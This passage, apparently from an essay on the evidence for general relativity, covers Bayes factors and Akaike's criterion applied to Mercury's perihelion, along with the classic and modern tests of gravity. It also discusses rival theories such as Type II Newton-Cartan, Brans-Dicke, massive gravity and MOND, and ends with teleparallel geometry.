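The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two densities, which is 28.6 before rounding. Almost all of it comes from the ratio of the two curves' widths, which is 50.04/2.0, or about 25. The remaining factor of 1.14 comes from where the observed value falls on each curve. The result favors general relativity because nearly all of its probability lies close to the value that astronomers observed, whereas the adjustable theory's probability is spread over a range of about 200 arcseconds. Poor published these figures in a paper arguing against relativity.

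Jefferys and Berger call general relativity the simpler theory for this reason. Their sense of simplicity does not quite match any in the earlier table, although having few adjustable parameters comes closest. A theory is simple in their sense if it concentrates its probability on a few possible results, however many equations it has and however hard they are to solve. This answers the complaint that there is no rule for weighing simplicity against accuracy. A Bayes factor combines this kind of simplicity with accuracy in a single number, because both affect how probable the data are under the theory.

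A Bayes factor of 28.6 is not overwhelming. It multiplies a person's prior odds, so an astronomer in 1920 who thought an adjustable Newtonian theory 100 times more probable than general relativity would still have favoured it by about 3.5 to 1 after taking this evidence into account.

Modern measurements make such caution much harder to justify. Park and colleagues give the main relativistic part of the advance as 42.9799 arcseconds per century, with an error of 0.0009. They isolated it within a computer model of the planets' motions, after fitting the strength of one relativistic effect to the data and finding that it agreed with Einstein's value. Clemence instead subtracted the Newtonian effects from the total. It is therefore safer to use only Park and colleagues' error and to assume that the anomaly matches the predicted 42.98. With a standard deviation of 0.0009, the density rises to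 about 443 on general relativity but stays at 0.0055 on the adjustable theory. The Bayes factor is then about 80,000, or about 49,000 if the measurement misses the prediction by one standard deviation. The astronomer who began at 100 to 1 in favour of Newton would end at several hundred to 1 in favour of Einstein.

The method does not automatically reward a sharp prediction, which counts heavily against a theory if it is wrong. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke and his colleagues reported that the Sun was flattened enough to contribute 4 arcseconds per century to Mercury's perihelion advance. Clemence's remainder of 42.56 ± 0.94 would then have fallen to 38.56. If we treat his error as a standard deviation, that is 4.7 standard deviations below general relativity's prediction, and the same calculation gives odds of roughly 900 to 1 in favour of the adjustable theory. Later measurements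 of the Sun's shape removed the problem.

### Does the result depend on the assumed spread?

The most doubtful step is the choice of 50 arcseconds for the spread. Jefferys and Berger admit that it looks arbitrary. A critic could suspect them of making the adjustable theory look bad by assuming too wide a spread. With a spread of 1,000 arcseconds, for example, the Bayes factor would be about 400, even though the theory and the data would be the same.

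They answer by finding the bell curve centred on zero that helps the adjustable theory most. Its spread is about 41.6 arcseconds, the same as the observed value, and the Bayes factor is then 27.76. They then allow any distribution that is symmetrical about zero and never rises as the effect gets larger, and the Bayes factor is still at least 15. The distribution that comes closest to this limit is flat out to about 46 arcseconds on either side of zero and has no probability beyond that, a shape nobody would have chosen without already knowing the answer. With the modern error, the corresponding minimum is about 38,000.

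The minimum Bayes factor also depends on the remaining conditions. An inner planet orbiting in roughly the same plane as Mercury can only make the perihelion advance, so a supporter of Vulcan could reasonably object to putting half the probability on negative values. Removing that half cuts the minimum from 15 to about 7.5. If any distribution is allowed, the supporter can put all the probability on exactly 41.6 arcseconds, and the Bayes factor drops to 0.81, slightly in favour of the adjusted theory. But this uses the same observation both to choose the hypothesis and to support it. Before 1859 there was no reason to expect an extra 41.6 arcseconds rather than 10 or 70.

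Jefferys and Berger, in *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, describe their approach as an objective quantification of Ockham's razor. That is fair for the lower bounds, given their conditions, but the conditions are judgements about what it was reasonable to expect. Some statisticians reject the whole approach, objecting that a hypothesis is either true or false, so it makes no sense to give it a probability, and that scientists who start from different probabilities can reach different conclusions from the same data. Jefferys and Berger reply that "probability" here means how plausible a hypothesis is, as when a geologist says that an earthquake is probable, and that scientists do disagree about plausibility. For Mercury, this disagreement matters less as measurements improve, because the Bayes factor becomes so large that only extreme starting odds can outweigh it.

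In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) repeats the calculation with an observed value of 43, an error of 0.5 and a spread of 20, which gives a Bayes factor of about 400. Costa calls the spread of 20 generous to Vulcan, but it isn't, because it places the observed value more than two standard deviations from zero. A spread of 43 would reduce the factor to about 140.

Costa then adds the failed searches for Vulcan. A planet large enough to explain the anomaly should have been visible, so the searches make a large effect improbable. Costa treats them as a measurement of zero for the planet's effect on Mercury, with an error of 5 arcseconds per century. This narrows the spread from 20 to 4.85 and raises the Bayes factor to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸. The searches do count heavily against Vulcan, but the size of the factor depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve. If there was one chance in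 a thousand that the searches had missed such a planet for some reason nobody considered, the factor falls to the order of 10⁵. The searches also count only against hidden matter, and an altered law of gravitation has to be tested on other planets and the Moon.

These calculations all treat Mercury's advance as evidence for general relativity, even though astronomers knew of it decades before Einstein published the theory. Whether evidence known beforehand can legitimately support a theory is a separate question about prediction. The calculations also compare general relativity only with repaired versions of Newton's theory, so they cannot show that it is better than every other possible theory.

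### Akaike's criterion

Another method trades fit against simplicity without requiring anyone to judge beforehand how plausible a hypothesis is. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike published it in the 1970s, and Forster and Sober (1994) brought it to the attention of philosophers in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*.

Akaike's criterion deals with overfitting, which occurs when a flexible model fits the random errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at about 12:00 fits reasonably well. The hypothesis that it cycles through exactly those three times fits perfectly, but will probably do worse next week. Akaike asked how well a model would do on average over all the data that the same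 process might produce. He found that each adjustable parameter inflates the apparent fit by a fixed amount, on average, and that one can correct for this by calculating

log L − d

where L is the probability (or density) of the data on the best-fitting version of the model, log is the natural logarithm, and d is the number of adjustable parameters. The model with the highest score should predict new data best.

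The criterion still favours Einstein on Poor's figures, but only slightly. General relativity has no parameter to adjust, so its score is log 0.16, or −1.82. The adjustable theory can match 41.6 exactly, which gives a density of 0.20 and a logarithm of −1.61. Subtracting 1 for its parameter brings its score to −2.61, which is 0.79 below general relativity's. A single measurement, however accurate, can never give general relativity a lead of more than 1, because the penalty depends on the number of parameters, not on how widely they could have varied.

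The penalty has much more effect when the same parameter must fit several planets. Hall's exponent can match Mercury or the Earth, but not both. A miss of four standard deviations on a second planet lowers log L by 8, far more than the penalty for one parameter. If the defender adds a new parameter for each planet, the fit recovers but the penalty grows. This comparison across planets matches the history better than the Mercury calculation does, since astronomers rejected Hall's law over its predictions for other bodies.

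Forster and Sober think Akaike's result helps to explain why scientists value simplicity and unity and distrust ad hoc theories. They think these qualities matter because they are connected with accurate prediction, so scientists need not assume in advance that nature is simple. Norton agrees that Akaike's criterion needs no such assumption, but thinks Forster and Sober extend it too far. Its derivation assumes that the true process is among the hypotheses in the model and that there are plenty of data. It also concerns random error, which was not the main issue between Copernicus and Ptolemy, for example. Norton concludes that there is no universal principle of parsimony, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular facts about the case.

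The Mercury case fits Norton's view well. A single anomaly is a small sample, so the score of 0.79 deserves little weight. The case against the repaired theories rests mostly on particular facts, such as the failure to find Vulcan, the shape of the Sun and the motion of the Moon. The Bayes factor also shows that, even before anyone checked these facts, a theory that could have been adjusted to fit many different values deserved less credit for fitting the actual one.

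### Classical and quantum mechanics

The same argument applies to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is simpler in that bodies always have definite positions and momenta, and its calculations are usually easier for large objects, but Schrödinger's equation is linear, and the same few quantum principles explain both why atoms are stable and which colours of light they emit. The two theories predict different things about atoms, and experiments agree with quantum mechanics, so the choice between them doesn't depend on which is simpler. Before quantum mechanics, physicists could make classical physics fit an atom's spectrum by modelling the atom as a set of charges on springs and choosing the stiffness of each spring to match a line. This requires a new adjustable number for every line, whereas quantum mechanics calculates all of hydrogen's main lines from Planck's constant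 and the mass and charge of the electron, which are known from other experiments. The argument works only where predictions differ, so it cannot decide between quantum mechanics and a theory such as Bohmian mechanics, which gives particles definite positions but is designed to make the same predictions.

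## Do the tests that refuted Newton single out general relativity?

Mercury's orbit favours general relativity over Newton's theory and its known repairs. But an observation that refutes one theory supports every rival that predicts it, so the case for general relativity also depends on which other theories pass the same tests.

### Starlight in 1919

General relativity predicts that the Sun deflects starlight grazing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory predicts a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds if gravity acts on light and none if it does not. To measure the deflection, astronomers photograph stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and compare their positions with those in photographs of the same stars taken at night.

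The British astronomers Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington organised two expeditions for the eclipse of 29 May 1919, one to Sobral in Brazil and one to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. Scaled to the Sun's edge, the three telescopes gave these results:

| Site | Telescope | Deflection (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral | 4-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
| Príncipe | Astrographic lens | 1.61 ± 0.30 |
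| Sobral | Astrographic lens | 0.93 |

The errors are probable errors, like Poor's for Mercury, so the standard deviations are about one and a half times as large. The 4-inch result is then six standard deviations above the Newtonian value and 1.3 above Einstein's. Cloud hid most of the stars at Príncipe, and the result there is within two standard deviations of both values.

The third result is close to the Newtonian value, and the astronomers gave it almost no weight. The star images were blurred, which they blamed on the Sun's heat distorting the mirror that fed the telescope. A change of focus can also change the scale of a photograph, which moves the star images outwards or inwards much as gravity would. If the scale stayed the same, the plates implied a deflection of 1.52 arcseconds.

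The astronomers had noticed the blurring at Sobral, long before anyone calculated a deflection, though critics have suspected them of discarding the result because it disagreed with Einstein. In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the plates with a modern machine and obtained 1.55 ± 0.34. Radio astronomers have since measured the deflection of radio waves from distant quasars, and their results match general relativity to about one part in ten thousand.

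### Gamma rays in a tower and radar past the Sun

According to Wolf and colleagues, the physicists John Wheeler and Robert Dicke both remarked at a 1957 conference that the evidence for general relativity was not much better than it had been a few years after Einstein published the theory. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka improved that evidence in 1960 by sending gamma rays up and down a 22.5-metre tower at Harvard. General relativity predicts that the frequency changes by 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵ on each trip. Newton's theory has one universal time, so clocks at the top and bottom of the tower should agree.

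Iron-57 nuclei in a crystal emit and absorb gamma rays within an extremely narrow range of frequencies. Pound and Rebka moved the source slowly towards and away from an iron absorber, which added a known Doppler shift, and used the change in absorption to calculate the gravitational shift. The shifts for upward and downward trips differed by 5.13 ± 0.51 parts in 10¹⁵, against a prediction of 4.92. Pound and Joseph Snider later confirmed the prediction to about one per cent.

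This experiment refutes universal time, but it doesn't show that spacetime is curved. The shift Pound and Rebka measured would also appear if their tower were in a rocket with acceleration g. Light takes a time h/c to climb a height h, and by then the top of the tower has gained a speed of gh/c, so an observer there sees a Doppler shift of gh/c². Predicting the measured shift therefore requires only special relativity and the assumption that a tower on the Earth behaves like one in an accelerating rocket.

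In 1964 Irwin Shapiro proposed bouncing radar off a planet on the far side of the Sun. General relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity delays the echo by approximately

(4GM/c³) ln(4r₁r₂/b²)

where M is the Sun's mass, r₁ and r₂ are the distances of the Earth and the planet from the Sun, and b is the signal's closest distance to the Sun's centre. For Mercury and a signal that grazes the Sun, the delay is about 220 microseconds. Newton's particles of light would speed up as they fell towards the Sun, so the echo would return slightly early. Shapiro's team had confirmed the delay to within about 20 per cent by 1968.

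Bruno Bertotti, Luciano Iess and Paolo Tortora made a much more precise test in 2002, when the Cassini spacecraft passed behind the Sun on its way to Saturn. They measured how quickly the delay changed, which slightly shifts the frequency of a radio signal. The gas around the Sun also affects radio signals, but by an amount that depends on frequency, so they used several frequencies to remove this effect.

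Physicists state the result as a value of γ, the spatial curvature that a mass produces relative to what general relativity predicts. The deflection and the delay of light are both proportional to (1 + γ)/2. General relativity requires γ to be exactly 1, and the Cassini measurement gave 1 + (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵.

### A shrinking orbit

In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a neutron star that sends out regular radio pulses, orbiting another compact star every 7.75 hours. In Newton's theory, two such small, dense bodies would keep the same orbital period indefinitely. General relativity predicts that they emit gravitational waves, ripples in the curvature of spacetime that travel at the speed of light. The waves carry away energy, so the stars move closer together and their orbital period shortens.

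The arrival times of the pulses reveal two other relativistic effects. The point of closest approach advances by 4.2 degrees a year, and the pulsar's clock runs slower when it is closer to its companion and moving faster. Together these effects determine the masses of both stars, about 1.4 times the Sun's mass each. General relativity then predicts how quickly the orbital period falls, with no adjustable parameters.

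The period falls by about 76 microseconds a year. In the late 1970s, Taylor and colleagues announced a decrease at roughly the predicted rate, and after three decades of timing the measured and predicted rates agreed to within about 0.2 per cent. The masses are calculated from general relativity's own formulas, so the test is whether the theory can account for three measurements with two unknowns. To test another theory, physicists would have to recalculate the masses from its formulas before predicting the decrease.

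### Gravitational waves

The lecture course *Gravitation* (2019) lists gravitational waves among the differences between Newton's theory and general relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly, so it cannot travel as a wave.

The two detectors of the American observatory LIGO each use lasers to compare the lengths of two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. On 14 September 2015, both recorded a signal whose frequency rose from 35 to 250 cycles per second in a fraction of a second. At its peak, the gravitational wave changed the difference in length between the arms by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. The signal matched general relativity's prediction for two black holes, of about 36 and 29 solar masses, spiralling together and merging.

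On 14 January 2025 LIGO recorded a similar merger, GW250114, about three times as clearly. The black holes had masses of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses. In *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114*, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations (2025) used the signal from before and after the merger to test the theory.

A newly merged black hole gives off waves like a struck bell, with several tones that quickly fade. In general relativity, the frequency and fading time of every tone depend only on the hole's mass and spin. One tone is therefore enough to calculate the mass and spin, and any other tone tests the theory. The collaborations began by fitting two fading tones of unknown frequency to the data after the merger, and found values that broadly matched the two strongest tones general relativity predicts. They also estimated how far parts of the signal could depart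 from the theory's predictions:

| Part of the signal | Range of departures with 90% probability |
|---|---|
| Leading term in the waves' phase before the merger | −3% to +3% |
| Frequency of the main tone | 0% to +4% |
| Frequency of its first overtone | −19% to +46% |
| Frequency of a weaker, higher tone | −41% to +19% |

The first range is three times narrower than the one from a combined analysis of earlier events. The narrow range for the main tone comes from the whole signal and assumes that general relativity holds up to the merger. Using only the data from after the merger, the collaborations could narrow the frequency only to between 13 per cent below and 43 per cent above the prediction. A companion paper, *GW250114* (2025), reports that the final hole's surface area was greater than the combined area of the original two, as a theorem of Stephen Hawking's requires.

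Even a perfect match to these tones would not single out general relativity. In 1963, Roy Kerr discovered the geometry of rotating black holes in general relativity, and, as the collaborations point out, some other theories of gravity allow it too.

### What the solar-system tests have in common

Many of the other tests have the same limitation. General relativity's predictions for Mercury's orbit, the deflection of light, the redshift and the radar delay all depend on one solution of Einstein's equation, the Schwarzschild solution for the spacetime around a spherical mass. According to Wolf and colleagues, so do its predictions for several more recent tests, including the precession of a star's orbit around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Any theory that contains the same solution, or one that predicts the same paths and clock rates, passes all these tests.

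Other experiments test assumptions that many theories share. Newton's theory and general relativity both predict that different materials fall equally fast, so experiments that confirm this can rule out some rivals of general relativity, but not Newton's theory. Laser measurements of the Moon's distance have found no change in the strength of gravity over time, which also agrees with both theories.

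Some rivals, such as the teleparallel equivalent of general relativity, have the same equations of motion as Einstein's theory and so pass the same tests of this kind. Type II Newton-Cartan theory is more surprising because it is non-relativistic but still passes the solar-system tests.

### How a non-relativistic theory bends light

Newton-Cartan theory is the limit of general relativity as the speed of light grows without bound, and it makes Newton's predictions. Type II Newton-Cartan theory comes from the same procedure with one assumption changed. The change is easiest to see in the Schwarzschild solution, which gives the interval ds between nearby events as

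ds² = −c²(1 − r_s/r)dt² + dr²/(1 − r_s/r) + r²dΩ²

where dΩ is a small angle as seen from the centre. The length r_s is the Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c², which is about 3 kilometres for the Sun.

One obtains a non-relativistic theory by writing the metric as a series in powers of 1/c² and keeping the leading terms. The result depends on what happens to the mass M as c grows. If M stays fixed, the Schwarzschild radius r_s shrinks to zero, and the leading terms describe flat space and universal time. Newton's potential −GM/r appears in the next term. *Non-Relativistic Gravity and its Coupling to Matter* (Hansen, Hartong and Obers, 2020) confirms that orbits at this order are purely Newtonian, with no extra deflection of light.

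If M instead grows in proportion to c², r_s stays fixed. The formula for ds² is then already a term multiplied by c² plus a term without it, so the series stops there and nothing is lost. The first term gives the time that a clock records, N dt, with

N = √(1 − r_s/r)

and the other gives distances in space, dr²/N² + r²dΩ². Both are the same as in general relativity.

The theory is still non-relativistic. Its light cones flatten into sheets of simultaneous events, as in the ordinary Newtonian limit, and gravity acts instantly within each sheet. But time is no longer absolute. N varies with r, so a clock close to the Sun runs slower than one far away. Earlier versions of Newton-Cartan theory set this variation, which mathematicians call torsion, to zero and so excluded such solutions. Hansen and colleagues find that the kind of matter present determines whether time is absolute.

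Hansen, Hartong and Obers (2019), in *Gravity between Newton and Einstein*, show that orbits have the same shape as in general relativity. A body moving freely in this geometry conserves its angular momentum L and the energy

ε = ½(ṙ²/N² + L²/r²) − 1/(2N²)

where ṙ is the rate at which r changes along its path. Replacing ṙ with (L/r²)dr/dφ, where φ is the angle the body has swept out, and rearranging gives

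(dr/dφ)² = r⁴/L² − (1 − r_s/r)(r² − 2εr⁴/L²)

General relativity gives an equation of exactly the same form for the path of a planet or of light. Its constants relate differently to energy and angular momentum, but the possible curves are the same. A planet's perihelion therefore advances by the same amount, and light (for which ε is zero) bends by the same angle. The redshift also matches, because N is the same.

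This agreement extends beyond the solar system. Hansen and colleagues also derive the general-relativistic equation for the structure of a star and the standard solutions for an expanding universe.

But the theory has no gravitational waves. In a relativistic theory, a weak disturbance φ in empty space obeys an equation of the form

∇²φ − (1/c²)∂²φ/∂t² = 0

The equation has wave solutions because it relates the field's changes in space to its changes in time. In an expansion in 1/c², the time term is of higher order than the space term, so the leading equation is ∇²φ = 0. The field then depends only on conditions at the same moment, as in Poisson's equation.

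### When did the evidence separate the two theories?

Wolf and colleagues conclude that experiments have only recently distinguished relativistic theories of gravity from non-relativistic ones. They call this conclusion "admittedly bizarre". On their account, type II Newton-Cartan theory passed almost every test until LIGO detected gravitational waves. They are right that the classic tests refuted Newton without showing that gravity is relativistic, but their claim that experiments made the distinction only recently is hard to defend.

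The Hulse-Taylor binary provided evidence for gravitational waves more than thirty years before LIGO did. Wolf and colleagues rightly call this evidence indirect, since nobody detected the waves themselves, but it still counts against Type II theory. That theory has no waves to carry energy away from the binary, so it doesn't explain why the orbit shrinks. Its defenders would need another cause, such as friction with unseen gas, whose effect happened to match general relativity's prediction to a fraction of a per cent.

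Keeping more terms of the series would not help either, because type II theory comes from an expansion in even powers of 1/c only, and in general relativity the loss of orbital energy first appears in the equations of motion at order 1/c⁵. Hartong, Obers and Oling (2022) note in *Review on Non-Relativistic Gravity* that odd powers can capture effects of the time gravity takes to travel.

Moving clocks give an even simpler test. In type II theory a clock records N dt, which depends on where the clock is but not on how fast it moves. A clock in a GPS orbit should then run fast by about 530 parts in 10¹². General relativity predicts about 446, because it includes the slowing due to the satellite's speed. In 1977 an atomic clock on NTS-2, an American satellite that tested GPS technology, ran fast by 442.5 parts in 10¹². Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that higher orders of the expansion bring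 in relativistic effects, so a defender could recover the missing term, but only by making the theory more relativistic.

Physicists had strong evidence for special relativity even before that. Muons, which are unstable particles, live longer when they move fast, and by the 1970s experimenters at CERN were storing muons that lasted 29 times as long as muons at rest. Wolf and colleagues limit their claim to experiments on gravity, so the muon results don't count against it. But a physicist choosing a theory of gravity in 1975 could use all the evidence available. Someone who accepted type II theory would have had to explain why everything in a laboratory obeys special relativity while gravity, which acts on all of it, does not.

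No physicist in 1975 faced this choice, because the geometry behind type II theory first appeared in print in 2014 and its full equations in 2019. So physicists in the 1920s didn't ignore a known rival. But the late publication doesn't make the earlier evidence any stronger, because a result that two theories both entail fits both, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

How physicists found the theory matters more. They started with general relativity's solution, which already gave the right orbit for Mercury, and chose an expansion that preserved it, rather than proposing a non-relativistic account of gravity and then discovering that it predicted the orbit correctly. Hartong and colleagues note that expanding the same relativistic spacetime in different coordinates can produce different non-relativistic ones, and they describe the physical interpretation of the strong-field version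 as "still under construction". It is also odd to apply that version to the solar system, because it keeps every power of r_s/r but drops terms in v²/c², and r_s/r and v²/c² are about the same size for a planet in orbit.

So type II theory is better understood as an approximation to general relativity than as a serious competitor. Its success shows that the orbits and the bending of light depend on the curvature of space and on clocks running at different rates in different places, but not on gravity having a finite speed.

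### Rivals with an adjustable parameter

Type II theory has no parameter that brings it closer to general relativity in the solar system, because the two already agree there exactly. Other rivals can approach general relativity as closely as anyone likes. The best known is Brans-Dicke theory, which Carl Brans and Robert Dicke published in 1961. It adds a field that makes the strength of gravity vary from place to place, and a number ω that determines how much the field matters. The larger ω is, the closer the theory comes to general relativity. Its value for γ is

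γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω)

and it multiplies general relativity's figure for the advance of Mercury's perihelion by (4 + 3ω)/(6 + 3ω).

In the 1960s a small value of ω was quite plausible. With ω = 5, Mercury's perihelion advances by 38.9 arcseconds per century, almost exactly the advance left to explain if the Sun was as flat as Dicke's measurements suggested. Starlight bends by 1.63 arcseconds, which the 1919 plates were not precise enough to distinguish from 1.75. Within two standard deviations, Cassini's result allows γ to be at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ below 1. So ω must be greater than about 40,000, and the theory's prediction for Mercury then differs from Einstein's by less than a thousandth of an arcsecond per century.

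Cassini therefore ruled out the version of Brans-Dicke theory that Dicke had reason to propose, but not the theory with a large enough ω. GW250114 similarly constrained dynamical Chern-Simons gravity, which adds a term that treats left and right differently. The collaborations estimate that this theory remains possible if the length that sets the size of its effects is below about 32 or 40 kilometres, depending on how the black hole vibrates.

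Pitts (2011), in *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory*, argues that some choices of this kind may never be settled. His clearest case is the mass of the photon, the particle of light. In Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism the photon has no mass. Alexandru Proca's theory gives it a mass m, and each value of m gives a different theory. The mass adds a term to the wave equation:

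∇²φ − (1/c²)∂²φ/∂t² − (m²c²/ħ²)φ = 0

The potential around a charge at rest is then proportional to e^(−r/λ)/r instead of 1/r, where λ = ħ/(mc). At distances much shorter than λ, the two potentials are almost the same. Measurements of magnetic fields in the solar wind put the photon's mass below about 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts (in units of energy), so λ is at least about 200 million kilometres, more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

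Maxwell's and Proca's theories are not empirically equivalent, so the choice between them is more than a choice of notation. They also differ in more than the value of a number, because Maxwell's equations leave the potentials partly undetermined, so that different potentials describe the same physical situation, whereas Proca's equations determine them fully. Pitts adds that their predictions still nearly agree after physicists quantize both theories, which is not true of every such pair.

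If the photon has no mass, the underdetermination is permanent, because no experiment can refute every version of Proca's theory. But an experiment could refute Maxwell's theory by detecting a photon mass, if the mass is large enough. The history of neutrinos shows that such a discovery is a real possibility. Physicists long treated neutrinos as massless, until experiments around 2000 showed that they change type in flight, which requires at least some of them to have mass.

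A Bayes factor helps less here than it did with Vulcan. Suppose someone thinks that, if Proca's theory is true, there is a probability of one half that the photon's mass is large enough for a new experiment to detect. If the experiment finds nothing, their odds in favour of Maxwell double. But someone who expected a mass far below the experiment's reach has almost no reason to change their mind.

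Gravity may be another such case. In general relativity, a graviton, the quantum of gravity, would have no mass. In 1970 physicists found that the simplest theory with a massive graviton does not make nearly the same predictions as general relativity, even when the mass is very small. However small the mass, it predicts that light is deflected by 1.31 arcseconds, only three-quarters of Einstein's value. Arkady Vainshtein suggested in 1972 that the simple calculation breaks down near a massive body and that a full one would restore agreement. Many versions also had solutions with negative energy, a fault that theorists removed from one family of theories around 2010. Pitts calls the status of massive gravity controversial and does not claim that all theories have rivals of this kind.

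Gravitational-wave observations limit the graviton's mass because, if the graviton had mass, low-frequency waves would travel more slowly than high-frequency ones, distorting the signal. The earlier LIGO and Virgo detections put the mass below about 10⁻²³ electronvolts. Better measurements could lower this limit, like the limit on the photon's mass, but never to zero.

### Dark matter or a different law of gravity?

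Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the visible matter can explain. If most of a galaxy's mass M were near its centre, where most of its light comes from, a star orbiting at a distance r would have a speed of about √(GM/r), which falls with distance. The observed speed usually stays nearly constant far beyond the bright part of the galaxy. General relativity does not explain this any better than Newton's theory. Stars orbit at around 200 kilometres per second, so the relativistic corrections, which are of order v²/c², are less than one part in a million and far too small to account for the difference.

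Astronomers face the same choice as they did with Uranus and Mercury, between unseen matter and a change in the law. Most posit dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light and outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom instead proposed modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. In this theory, when Newton's acceleration GM/r² falls well below a constant a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, the true acceleration is √(a₀GM/r²). Setting this equal to v²/r for a circular orbit gives

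v⁴ = GMa₀

The distance r cancels out, so the speed is the same at every distance. For a galaxy with 60 billion solar masses of ordinary matter, it is about 180 kilometres per second.

This is a clear case of transient underdetermination, because the two proposals make different predictions about many things astronomers can observe. Wolf and colleagues group relativistic versions of MOND with other modified theories of gravity that future observations could confirm or exclude.

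The best evidence for MOND comes from galaxies. In 2016 Stacy McGaugh, Federico Lelli and James Schombert compared accelerations at about 2,700 points in 153 galaxies and found that the visible matter predicts the total acceleration with little scatter. MOND entails such a relation, whereas supporters of dark matter have to derive it from the complicated process of galaxy formation.

Observations of larger systems favour dark matter. The Bullet Cluster is two clusters of galaxies that have passed through each other. Most of their ordinary matter is hot gas, which slowed down in the collision, but the bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the mass kept going. Dark matter also fits the pattern of hot and cold spots in the radiation left over from the early universe very well. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a relativistic form of MOND in 2021 that fits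 this pattern too, but they had to add fields that behave much like dark matter in the early universe.

In August 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from a collision of two neutron stars arrived within two seconds of each other after travelling for about 130 million years. This ruled out alternatives to general relativity in which gravity and light travel at noticeably different speeds, including the original form of the best-known relativistic version of MOND. In 2024, data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps distant galaxies, showed that almost six million galaxies and quasars had clustered over time as general relativity with dark matter predicts.

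On balance this evidence favours dark matter, but nobody has identified what it consists of. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment uses several tonnes of liquid xenon deep underground to search for collisions with dark-matter particles. It detected none in the results reported in 2024 and 2025. Those results exclude some kinds of particle, but others would interact too weakly to be detected. The strength of the interaction is thus an adjustable parameter, much like the mass of Proca's photon.

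Pairs of stars in our part of the galaxy may offer a cleaner test. When two stars are more than several thousand times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, their acceleration towards each other falls below a₀. MOND then predicts that they orbit about 20 per cent faster than they would under Newton's theory, and so small a space contains too little dark matter to have the same effect.

Two groups have looked for this in data from the Gaia space telescope and disagree. Kyu-Hyun Chae reported in 2023 that widely separated pairs move faster than Newton predicted. Indranil Banik and colleagues found in 2024 that the 8,611 pairs they analysed move as Newton predicted. Much of the dispute concerns pairs in which one star has an unseen companion, whose pull can look like extra gravity. The European Space Agency planned Gaia's next data release for December 2026. It covers five and a half years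 of observations, almost twice as long as the last release, and the longer record should make hidden companions easier to find.

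## Which theories agree on every prediction, and what do they disagree about?

General relativity has two rivals that predict the same orbits, clock rates and gravitational waves, but in both of them spacetime is flat. Newton's theory of gravity has one such rival, Newton-Cartan theory, in which spacetime is curved. Astronomers can't decide between theories that share all these predictions, however long they observe. They may be able to decide between dark matter and MOND with longer records of double stars, because those two proposals predict different orbits. Philosophers often count the main versions of quantum mechanics as agreeing on every prediction too, but some of them make different predictions, and how far the others agree is disputed.

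### Curvature, torsion and non-metricity

General relativity needs a metric, which gives times and distances, and a connection, which is a rule for carrying an arrow from one point to the next while keeping it parallel to itself. The coefficients Γ^μ_νλ in the geodesic equation express that rule, and Einstein calculated them from the metric. But the metric and the connection are logically independent, as Beltrán Jiménez, Heisenberg and Koivisto (2019) explain in *The Geometrical Trinity of Gravity*, so one can keep the metric and choose a different connection.

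The surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere, shows how much depends on the choice. Under the rule that general relativity uses, an arrow carried along a great circle keeps a constant angle to the circle. If someone carries an arrow from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back up to the Pole, the arrow returns turned through 90 degrees. Curvature measures this turning. Round a small loop with sides u and v, an arrow V changes by

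δV^α = R^α_βμν V^β u^μ v^ν

with a sign that depends on the direction of travel.

A navigator might instead treat two arrows as parallel if they have the same compass bearing. An arrow that points north-east then still points north-east after any round trip, so the curvature is zero. But parallelograms no longer close. Suppose that two ships start at 60 degrees north. One sails 100 kilometres north and then 100 kilometres east, while the other sails 100 kilometres east and then 100 kilometres north. They finish about 2.7 kilometres apart, because the meridians converge towards the Pole. Torsion measures this gap:

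T^α_μν = Γ^α_μν − Γ^α_νμ

A mapmaker might use a grid of latitude and longitude, and treat two arrows as equal if they look the same on the map. Round trips change nothing, and parallelograms on the map close, so curvature and torsion are both zero. But an arrow that spans one degree of longitude is 111 kilometres long at the equator and only 56 kilometres long at 60 degrees north. Non-metricity measures how lengths change as arrows move:

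Q_αμν = ∇_α g_μν

where ∇_α is the rate of change in the direction α, as judged by the chosen rule.

All three rules describe the same globe, with the same distances between cities, but they differ on which paths are straight. Under the navigator's rule, straight lines are lines of constant bearing, so a ship on a great circle is always turning, even though it is taking the shortest route.

### Two flat versions of general relativity

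The teleparallel equivalent of general relativity uses a connection with torsion but no curvature, like the navigator's. The symmetric teleparallel equivalent uses one with non-metricity but no torsion or curvature, like the mapmaker's. "Teleparallel" means parallel at a distance. A round trip never turns an arrow, so one can say whether two distant arrows are parallel without specifying a route between them. Élie Cartan devised the first version in the early 1920s, and Einstein worked on it from 1928, hoping to unify gravity with electromagnetism, as Mulder and Read (2025) recount in *Is Spacetime Curved?*.

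These theories make the same predictions as general relativity because of how their equations are derived. Physicists usually derive equations of motion from an action, a number that a theory assigns to each possible history of a system. Small changes to the actual history that keep its end points fixed leave the action unchanged to first order. For a particle, the action is the sum of some quantity along its path. Adding the rate of change of a function F(x) to that quantity changes the action by F(end) − F(start). All the paths being compared share the same end points, so their actions change by the same amount, and the particle's actual path stays the same.

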